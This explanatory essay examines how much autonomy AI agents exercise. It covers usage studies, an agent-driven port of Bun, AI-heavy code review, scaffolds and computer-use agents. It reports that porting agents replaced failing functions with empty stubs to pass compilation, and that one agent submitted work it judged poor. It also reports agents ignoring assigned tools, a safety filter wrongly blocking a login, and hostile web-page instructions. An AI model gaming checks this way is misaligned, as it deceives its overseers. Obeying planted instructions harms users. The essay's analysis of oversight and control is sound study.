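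The people who trust the agent most also stop it most often, and both habits are part of one way of supervising it. A developer who approves every command can refuse the mistaken 1 March edit before the agent makes it, so they have little reason to interrupt. With auto-approval on, the developer sees the edit only as it happens and has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring.

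That is probably true of many of them, though the averages don't show that the same people do both. Some users could approve everything and look away while others watch closely. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most experienced accounts are also unusual, because the analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. Even these users let ten turns in eleven run without interrupting, and the data don't distinguish the turns that went well from the turns nobody watched.

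In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8% of the sample, appeared irreversible. The researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human where there was none. They therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

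Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes tedious when there are hundreds, so people tend to stop doing so on the tasks where the agent has the most choices to make. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a user can run the result to see whether it works. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

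### Why the agent stops to ask

Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for these stops and interruptions in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for a missing password or other access (12%), or get approval before acting (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

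Any agent would make some of these stops, since it can't log in without a password. Others happen because Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and some may come from product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before changing anything. The researchers warn that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. But when an agent offers two approaches, it leaves the user a decision it could have made alone. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training may instil drives in AI, but these stops are modest evidence that developers can also train in a habit of deferring. They are little evidence of what an agent would do if deferring made it fail.

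### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concluded that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, human habit limits agents' autonomy, which could rise quickly even without better models.

Part of the argument is that the longest turns grew steadily while Anthropic was releasing new models. If ability alone had driven the growth, each release should have produced a jump. This is fair evidence that something else also contributed, but it doesn't show that the models had unused ability. Turn length also depends on how fast the model runs, how many agents share the job and who is using the product. People also move to a new model gradually, which would smooth out a jump. Anthropic attributes the fall after mid-January mainly to changes in its users and their projects.

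Another argument for an overhang comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 during those months, so ability and autonomy may have risen together, whereas an overhang requires ability to be ahead of autonomy.

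The comparison with METR's measurements is weaker still. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes in the main text of its study that these figures together suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle, although it says in a footnote that it is not trying to reason across the two. But METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in about 43 minutes, roughly the length of that turn. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes, so a user who wants four good results out of five has reason to check fairly often.

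The claim could still be true, but Anthropic's data can't test it because the people it observed chose their own level of supervision. A test would assign similar jobs at random to close or loose supervision and compare the finished work. Until someone runs one, the data support the narrower conclusion that an agent's autonomy in use depends on its users and its product as well as its model.

### Which decisions people keep

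Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined who made which decisions, because a short turn can contain an important decision and a long one may contain only routine edits. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. The paper distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

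On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per request. The number of actions per request fell to about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The two kinds of decision can overlap. Whether a warranty ends on 28 February or 1 March can look like a coding detail, but it also determines what the shop owes its customers. The shares also don't measure how much each decision mattered. Still, Claude was far from being a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it chose most of the steps and nearly a third of the plan within the jobs people gave it.

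Agents did more work per request for users with more expertise. Anthropic had Claude rate, on a five-point scale, how well each user seemed to understand the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. Requests from novices led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while those from experts led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference reflects what the two groups were doing. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale added 9% to the number of actions. That is about 40% over four steps, whereas the number of actions more than doubled before these adjustments.

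Experts also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of other users. Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else.

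These results suggest that agents still depend on users who know what a good answer looks like. They may overstate the effect of expertise, though, because the ratings of expertise and success overlap. The expertise rating depended partly on what the user asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests is more likely to get the passing tests that count as verified success. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, and it left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

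Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in a running system, unlike those in a draft, may reach customers before a reviewer sees them.

### What one engineer supplied to the Bun port

The port of Bun is at the far end of the range. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. This led to crashes and leaks, and he wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner worked for the company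 whose unreleased model, Claude Fable 5, did much of the work.

He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that assigned tasks to many copies of Claude. One copy wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to assume it was wrong. At the busiest times, 64 copies were working at once.

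Sumner chose the goal and set the two main rules, which were to convert everything at once and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible. Before the agents translated anything, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and this discussion was turned into a written guide for every later agent. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. According to Anthropic's guide *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, this trial exposed two critical problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole translation.

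Sumner kept watching the workflows for most of the 11 days and had to correct them. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began setting aside and discarding one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when the task was to make every part of the program compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This resembles reward hacking, since the code compiled without doing what it was meant to do. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject code that came with long excuses for a workaround, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He usually corrected the process this way and had the agents redo the code.

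The existing software supplied almost everything else the agents needed to know. The Zig code was an exact specification, so nobody had to decide what Bun should do. Rust's compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which served as a queue of tasks. Bun's test suite was the most important resource, with more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million separate checks on Linux. It was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test both the old and new versions. The suite, which people had spent years preparing, gave the agents an objective way to tell whether they were finished. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and merged the new version once every test passed.

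The tests did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since repaired. In one, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner had read a lot of the code side by side with the original, but the change added just over a million lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have meant more than 60 lines a minute, day and night.

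A port is close to ideal work for agents because they have an old version to copy, which they wouldn't have for a new product. A ready-made test suite isn't essential, however. Anthropic's guide also describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of its product groups, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had Claude compare the two versions in seven realistic situations and treated any difference from the old version as a fault in the new one.

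Both accounts come from the company that sells the agent. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do by hand what the agents did for about $165,000 at API prices, but nobody can check that estimate. The result is easier to confirm. In July, the programmer Simon Willison checked Claude Code and reported that it contained Bun 1.4.0, the Rust version, which Bun had so far offered to the public only as a preview (Willison, 2026). The port shows that agents can choose nearly all the steps in a very large job, but they didn't work independently for the 11 days, because Sumner was correcting the process throughout.

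### When agents write more than people can read

Few firms have a million checks for every change. Most rely more on code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so the study shows what happens under favourable conditions.

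Output per active developer doubled after ten months. The main estimate of AI's effect was smaller, a 1.46-fold increase, and came from comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

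| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds. The number that no colleague reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

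He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They found that those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as the rest to get a human review, and spent about 20% longer between the first review and the merge. Human review became less common overall because there were more changes to review. Changes that got a careful human reading moved through the queue more slowly than before, and the company kept pace by letting a growing share bypass it.

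Code quality did not drop suddenly afterward. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are coarse, since they miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Fewer reversals could also mean that fewer people were checking for problems.

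Open-source projects give a more mixed picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers public AI software from 224 organisations, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship by the end of the period. About 80% of pull requests without such traces got a formal human review throughout, the same rate as before coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the calculation is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors caused it. Among a group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Even at the start of that decline, before agents arrived, they were getting less review than others.

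Many developers now use AI to help review code. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026), 79% of developers used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own. Interviews for the same study suggest that the growing number of pull requests may push people towards AI review.

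Karnofsky expected developers to drop human checks after experience had shown that they were unnecessary. Individual users who gradually switch on auto-approval roughly fit that description. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review declined because there was too much to read, and the reassuring figures on reversals could only come afterwards. That is closer to Gwern's prediction that people would approve more and read less. The company did replace some of the human review with automated review, which Narayanan and Kapoor could count as a form of control, provided someone checks how well the automated reviewers do.

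## What the software around the model contributes

In the Bun port, Jarred Sumner usually corrected the workflows that directed the agents rather than the code. If results depend that much on the software around the model, called the scaffold, some of the credit given to models belongs to the people who write scaffolds, and an agent may be closer to an ordinary tool than it looks. Researchers have tested how much a scaffold contributes by changing it while keeping the model the same.

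### What a scaffold does during a long job

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding scaffolds, which range from about 100 lines to more than a million, and finds the same basic parts in nearly all of them. Replacing the shop's payment library overnight would use all of these parts.

The scaffold begins each request with a list of tools. Each entry names a tool, describes what it does and lists the details the model has to supply, such as a file name. The model uses a tool by writing its name and those details in a fixed format, and the scaffold then runs the matching program. The smallest scaffold in the comparison, mini-SWE-agent, has a single tool, the command shell, while Claude Code has 43. Long lists cost money because a model keeps nothing between requests, so over twenty exchanges the scaffold sends the list twenty times (Alier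 Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*).

Permissions determine which commands run immediately, which wait for a person's approval and which never run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines written rules with a second model that reviews requests for approval. It also has a sandbox, which uses the operating system to isolate the agent's programs from the rest of the machine.

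The next problem is memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and several hundred commands with their results would overflow it. Many scaffolds therefore use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. In the tests for *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that change over time, Claude Code did this when its window was about 80% full and Codex at about 90%. The summary has to keep the information the agent still needs. If it left out the approach that the payment agent abandoned around midnight, the agent might try it again at three in the morning.

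Retries and checks deal with smaller mistakes. SWE-agent, a scaffold from 2024, returned an error message whenever the model's reply didn't fit the required format, and prompted the model again until a reply did. It also ran each edit through a linter, a program that detects faulty code, and discarded edits that failed.

For a large job, the scaffold can start sub-agents, each with its own context window and a narrower task, such as finding every file that mentions the old payment library. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that developers disagree about how much control over sub-agents to give the model. Codex leaves these decisions to the model, giving it tools to start, instruct and close sub-agents. Google's Gemini CLI sets each sub-agent a deadline and a maximum number of turns, and allows it one last turn to report when time runs out.

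Scaffolds can also stop an unfinished job at a limit on steps, time or money, and even mini-SWE-agent has limits on steps and cost.

### From special commands to a bare shell

The case for elaborate scaffolds was strongest in 2024. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need an interface made for them, much as programmers work better with a good editor. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for searching a project, viewing 100 lines of a file at a time and replacing a range of lines. This agent fixed 18.0% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 from real Python projects. The same model fixed 11.0% with an ordinary command shell, and 7.3% when the researchers also left out a worked example of how to proceed.

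The group advertised a gain of 10.7 percentage points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with its example to the shell without one. The gain was 7 points when both had the example and 9 when neither did. Those are still large gains, given that the model was unchanged.

The researchers then altered SWE-agent one part at a time. Without its editing command, it fixed 10.3% of the faults. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines cut the score to 12.7%, and keeping the full output of every old command, instead of only the last five, cut it to 15.0%. The agent scored 15.7% with no search tool, but 12.0% with one that displayed matches one by one, because it tended to go through all of them until it ran out of money or space.

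The same group later wrote mini-SWE-agent. According to its package page, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the group emphasized tools and special interfaces in 2024, but the new agent has neither. It is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more for set-up. The page reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked for clarity and fairness. The rise from 18% can't show which scaffold is better, because the tasks are different and the models are much newer. But the score shows that newer models can fix most faults of this kind with only a shell. SWE-bench now runs every model in mini-SWE-agent when comparing the models themselves.

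The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best models in a minimal scaffold with the best complete agents over time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, outside developers' scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI warns that this may not be because models need scaffolds less. The benchmark may have become too easy to distinguish good agents from very good ones, or scaffold developers may not yet have caught up with the newest models.

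### What Claude Code and Codex add

Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex than anyone has put into a 100-line loop, so METR's critics suspected that its plain scaffolds made models look less capable than they were. METR (2026) tested this in February. One of its scaffolds, ReAct, takes an action, returns the result to the model and repeats. The other, Triframe, has one copy of the model advise on strategy, several propose an action and several more rate the proposals, then runs the highest-rated one.

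METR had measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then repeated the measurements with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (words and word fragments) barely changed its result.

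Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check on the work, but METR tests them with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex still often ended by offering to do more "if you want." In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR acknowledges that its adapted versions of both products had some flaws and might do moderately better with small changes.

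A test of scientific work gave a very different result for the same model. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the findings of published papers. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists scores of 42% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold its staff had been using for this benchmark, and 33% in a general-purpose one. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists 78% for Opus 4.5 in that scaffold, at about half the cost of the CORE-Agent run. After this result, and after correcting a few grading errors by hand, the staff announced on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page that they considered the benchmark solved. The high score also depended on the model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored only 42% in Claude Code. Nobody changed the scaffold one part at a time, as the SWE-agent researchers did, so the source of the gain is unclear. The result may differ from METR's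 because METR compared Claude Code with a loop that leaves the model free to choose its method, which may have suited Opus 4.5 better than CORE-Agent did.

The scaffold also affected results in penetration testing, the practice of trying to break into computer systems with the owner's consent. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), GPT-5 solved 70 challenges on the first pass in Codex, 58 in a minimal scaffold called Pi and 57 in another, OpenCode. Codex cost more than twice as much, partly because it kept exploring after early dead ends where the other two stopped.

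### Similar scores at very different prices

Other experiments from 2026 mostly found that the scaffold changed how an agent worked much more than whether it succeeded. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, built six sets of tools that allowed nearly the same actions in different forms. They tested each set with three models, ten times on each of 65 software bugs, for 11,700 attempts in all. Each model fixed a similar share of the bugs with all six sets.

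Consistency changed more. With only a shell, the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, had a 2.0% chance of fixing the same fault in all nine attempts. Simple commands for searching, viewing and editing raised this to 9.4%, probably because they prevented malformed commands and broken edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 25.2% to 28.3%. Letting the models write short Python programs, which can combine several actions, cut the number of steps by 41.6% and the tokens by 56.3%. Tools for recording thoughts or tracking hypotheses had little effect, since the models mostly wrote what they would have written anyway.

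Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) got a similar result in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* by changing the tools inside Claude Code and Codex. Success rates stayed within three percentage points, while costs changed by up to a quarter. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds. The tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold, while success rates differed by at most eight percentage points. Each scaffold also had a typical way of failing that was the same with both models. OpenCode, for example, tended to loop idly until time ran out.

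Alier Forment and colleagues found the widest range in token use. They set a single six-step job, which included applying a supplied correction and opening a pull request, and checked the result in the repository instead of relying on the agent's report. A small model running on their own hardware completed the job in all seven scaffolds, but token use varied by a factor of 139. Pi was one of the two scaffolds that used the fewest tokens. That was an advantage on a short job with known steps, but in the penetration tests, where the agent had to search for a way in, Pi tended to stop early and probably missed some solutions as a result.

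### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

The largest difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and aim an agent has to discover by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, gives results for the same model in two scaffolds. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

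| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

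Astra's best score was 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons privately before it acts, made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. With the setting at "none", there is presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of earlier play probably accounts for most of the gain in that row.

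OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

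ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

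### Why memory mattered more than special commands

A scaffold helps most when it supplies something the task requires and the model lacks. GPT-4 Turbo was bad at editing files through a shell, so an editing command helped it a great deal. Later models can edit through a shell, so such a command adds little. Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the weakest of their models gained the most in consistency.

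Better training can't replace memory in the same way, because a model can't use text that the scaffold has thrown away. The loss matters less in software repair, where much of what the agent needs to remember is on disk. If the warranty agent forgets its first edit, it can open the file to see it, and it can rerun the test to get the same error. But in an ARC-AGI-3 game, what the agent has learned about the rules exists only in its record of earlier moves and the conclusions it drew from them.

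More memory can also make an agent perform worse. SWE-agent did worse when it kept the full output of every old command, much of which showed files as they were before later edits. The Provider Adapter kept the model's reasoning and condensed the rest.

METR measures a model's time horizon in a particular scaffold. Its comparison suggests that the choice of scaffold makes little difference on METR's own tasks, but given these results, it would be risky to assume the same for tasks in which the agent has to learn from its own experience for hours.

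### Whether needing a scaffold makes an agent a tool

One could argue that an agent is a tool, however capable it looks, because a model can do little without a scaffold. People wrote the loop, picked the tools and decided what the model would remember, and Astra's two scores show how much can depend on those decisions. On this view, a coding agent is like the program that backs up a company's files every night. That program works unattended, but nobody thinks of it as an actor, and whoever runs it can switch it off.

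One reply is that the scaffold can be very short. Mini-SWE-agent's loop contains no information about leap years or payment libraries, so the model has to choose the steps. Barbaste and colleagues' paper includes a working 90-line scaffold for others to copy. That small amount of human engineering can't explain how an agent repairs a large program it has never seen. According to ARC Prize, even the Provider Adapter preserves and condenses Astra's own work and adds no advice about the games.

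Models can also write parts of the scaffold. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a model running in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, can write a script that starts up to 1,000 sub-agents, with at most 16 running at a time. In another test by ARC Prize, Astra could run its own code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and for predicting patrols. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system that started from a bare shell and automatically revised its own tools, memory and sub-agents, using records of how earlier versions had performed. The revised system also worked with other families of models.

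The third reply is that models now learn in training what scaffolds once supplied. This may be true of the worked example that SWE-agent needed, and of compaction, which means summarising a session and continuing in a fresh window. *SWE-Milestone* reports that the models it tested in Codex were "natively trained" to do this. But such training can also make a model more dependent on one scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, which may be one reason they did so badly when the Standard harness removed it.

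Together, the replies refute the claim that people supply the agent's ability through the scaffold, because most of that ability is in the model and less and less of the rest has to come from a human programmer. They don't address the other half of the argument, which is about control. In every experiment described here, people chose the goal, what the agent could access and when it had to stop. Yang and colleagues switched off all permission prompts, but they set a time limit after which their software shut down the agent and everything it had started. ARC Prize let Astra write its own programs, but only inside a sandbox, and saw no evidence that it tried to break out.

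People can limit an agent through the software around the model or through written instructions. Software limits are much firmer because they don't depend on the model's cooperation. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents frequently ignored the set of tools they had been assigned. To keep an agent from using the command line to reach the online repository, the researchers gave its shell no password, so any attempt failed visibly. Yang and colleagues could not switch off one of Codex's editing tools, so they asked the agent in writing not to use it. The agent broke this instruction in under 1% of cases.

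### Depending on software and depending on people

The comparison with a backup program conflates dependence on software with dependence on people. The payment agent depends on its scaffold for every command it runs. One way to find out whether it also depends on people is to ask what would happen if everyone stopped working permanently.

If the scaffold requires approval for each command, the agent stops at the first one and waits. With auto-approval, which experienced Claude Code users often turn on, it works until it finishes or reaches a limit. If the developer also removed the limits, left a company card paying for the model and told the agent to keep improving the shop, it might run for months. It would still need the scaffold, but no person would have to do anything except keep the card valid.

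Needing a scaffold doesn't make an agent a tool in the strict sense, because the scaffold doesn't have to enforce human direction. It can stop for a person's approval, let the agent act without approval, or have another model decide whether to approve, as Codex does with its approval reviewer. A person chose that arrangement and can reverse it, but while it is active, nobody has to review individual commands.

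Three months alone would not make the payment agent an independent actor either, since it would still be working towards the developer's goal. People would have much less control if the agent could rewrite the part of the scaffold that holds its permissions and limits. The agent would still depend on software, but the limits would last only as long as it left them in place.

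## Browsing and computer-use agents

Coding agents work mostly through text, where a command either runs or returns an error message. Much other work happens in programs and websites that people operate with a mouse and keyboard, and computer-use agents work through the same screen. In principle, they can do anything a person can do there, including logging in, paying and sending messages. Developers therefore have to decide which steps to leave to the user.

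### From a screenshot to a click

When someone asks an agent to order a week's groceries, the scaffold runs the same kind of loop as for a coding agent, but it sends the model a screenshot along with the shopping list. The model returns an action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 410 from the top. The scaffold makes the click, waits for the page to change and sends the model a new screenshot.

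On a website, the scaffold can instead send the page's structure, the code that defines its text, buttons and fields. The model then picks a button by name, so it can't miss by a few pixels. But the structure may not convey what a photograph shows or how the page looks, and some desktop programs don't provide an equivalent.

Agents that work from screenshots make mistakes that don't arise on a command line. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AppAgent, a smartphone agent that can identify the right button and still fail because its tap lands slightly to one side. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes a booking site with a moving pop-up for this reason.

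Some scaffolds let the model return several actions at once, such as filling in every field of a form. This saves time, but the agent doesn't see the result of one action before taking the next.

### Why small errors add up

A grocery order can easily take 50 actions. If every action has to succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, an agent with 99% reliability per action would complete about 61% of orders (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% reliability, it would complete about 95%. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0. Over that many actions, the same two reliability levels would give success rates of about 4% and 73%.

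This formula no longer holds if the agent can correct its mistakes. When a click adds the wrong brand of coffee, the agent can see the error in the next screenshot and remove the coffee. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and corrected none. It then completes about 95% of its orders.

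But an agent can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can undo it. If it misreads the quantity on a shopping list, nothing in the later screenshots will look wrong, and it can't take back an email it has already sent. Mistakes also tend to occur together, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may repeat the same error at every step.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests that an agent's success rate on a long task may be the product of its success rates on many steps, and credits Toby Ord with pointing out that success would then decline exponentially with task length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. METR's curve, at its average slope for software tasks, gives about 35%. Agents' ability to recover from mistakes could explain part of the difference, though a mix of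 easy and hard tasks at each length would have a similar effect.

### Which steps the products of 2024 and 2025 handed back

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a test feature for developers. The developers supplied the scaffold, and therefore most of the safeguards. Anthropic advised them to run the agent on an isolated virtual machine, keep login details away from the model, and have a person confirm actions with real consequences, such as making a payment or accepting terms of service.

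OpenAI's Operator, launched in January 2025, worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers. It was designed to hand control to the user to log in, enter payment details or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. It was also supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse some sensitive jobs, such as bank transfers.

ChatGPT agent replaced it in July 2025 with similar rules. It asked permission before a purchase, and the user had to watch while it did certain things, such as sending email. Lee (2025) reports in *ChatGPT Agent* that the product combined a text browser, a visual browser and a command line, and that OpenAI trained it on hard tasks that required all three. It could read a long article as text, then switch to the visual browser to press a button.

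Lee's grocery tests show, on a small scale, how these agents did outside a benchmark. In June 2025, he gave Operator and Anthropic's agent an image of a shopping list with some items marked in red. Operator did better, but it read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15", left out the Cheerios and added several things he hadn't marked. After he corrected the list, it still put only 13 of the 16 items in the cart. A month later, ChatGPT agent added 15, missing only the onions.

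ChatGPT agent also once gave up after six minutes because it couldn't reach the login page for the shop, Harris Teeter. That page is on the site of Harris Teeter's owner, Kroger, and OpenAI's safety software blocked it as irrelevant to the conversation. The user is supposed to take over at the login page, so the software designed to protect the handover prevented it. Lee concluded that an agent that often does the wrong thing can be worse than useless.

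Mistakes like the 15 bananas are one reason to keep human confirmation. Another is that some of the strangers who write web pages may include instructions meant for the agent. The model receives the page and the user's request together and may mistake the page's instructions for the user's. If a person has to approve every payment, an agent that follows a hostile instruction still can't spend money without that approval.

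In Karnofsky's terms, these products were agents for most of the job and tools at a few chosen points. They decided where to click but left the purchase decision to the user. This division depends on how serious an action's consequences could be, whereas a coding agent with default settings may ask before every command, including harmless ones.

### OSWorld and its longer successor

OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, dates from 2024 and has 369 pass-or-fail tasks on ordinary desktop systems. Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks, in a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version called OSWorld-Verified.

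XLANG Lab and its collaborators argued that that score overstated agents' progress in using desktop computers because the tasks were short and rarely involved more than two programs. Their 108 new tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the old ones.

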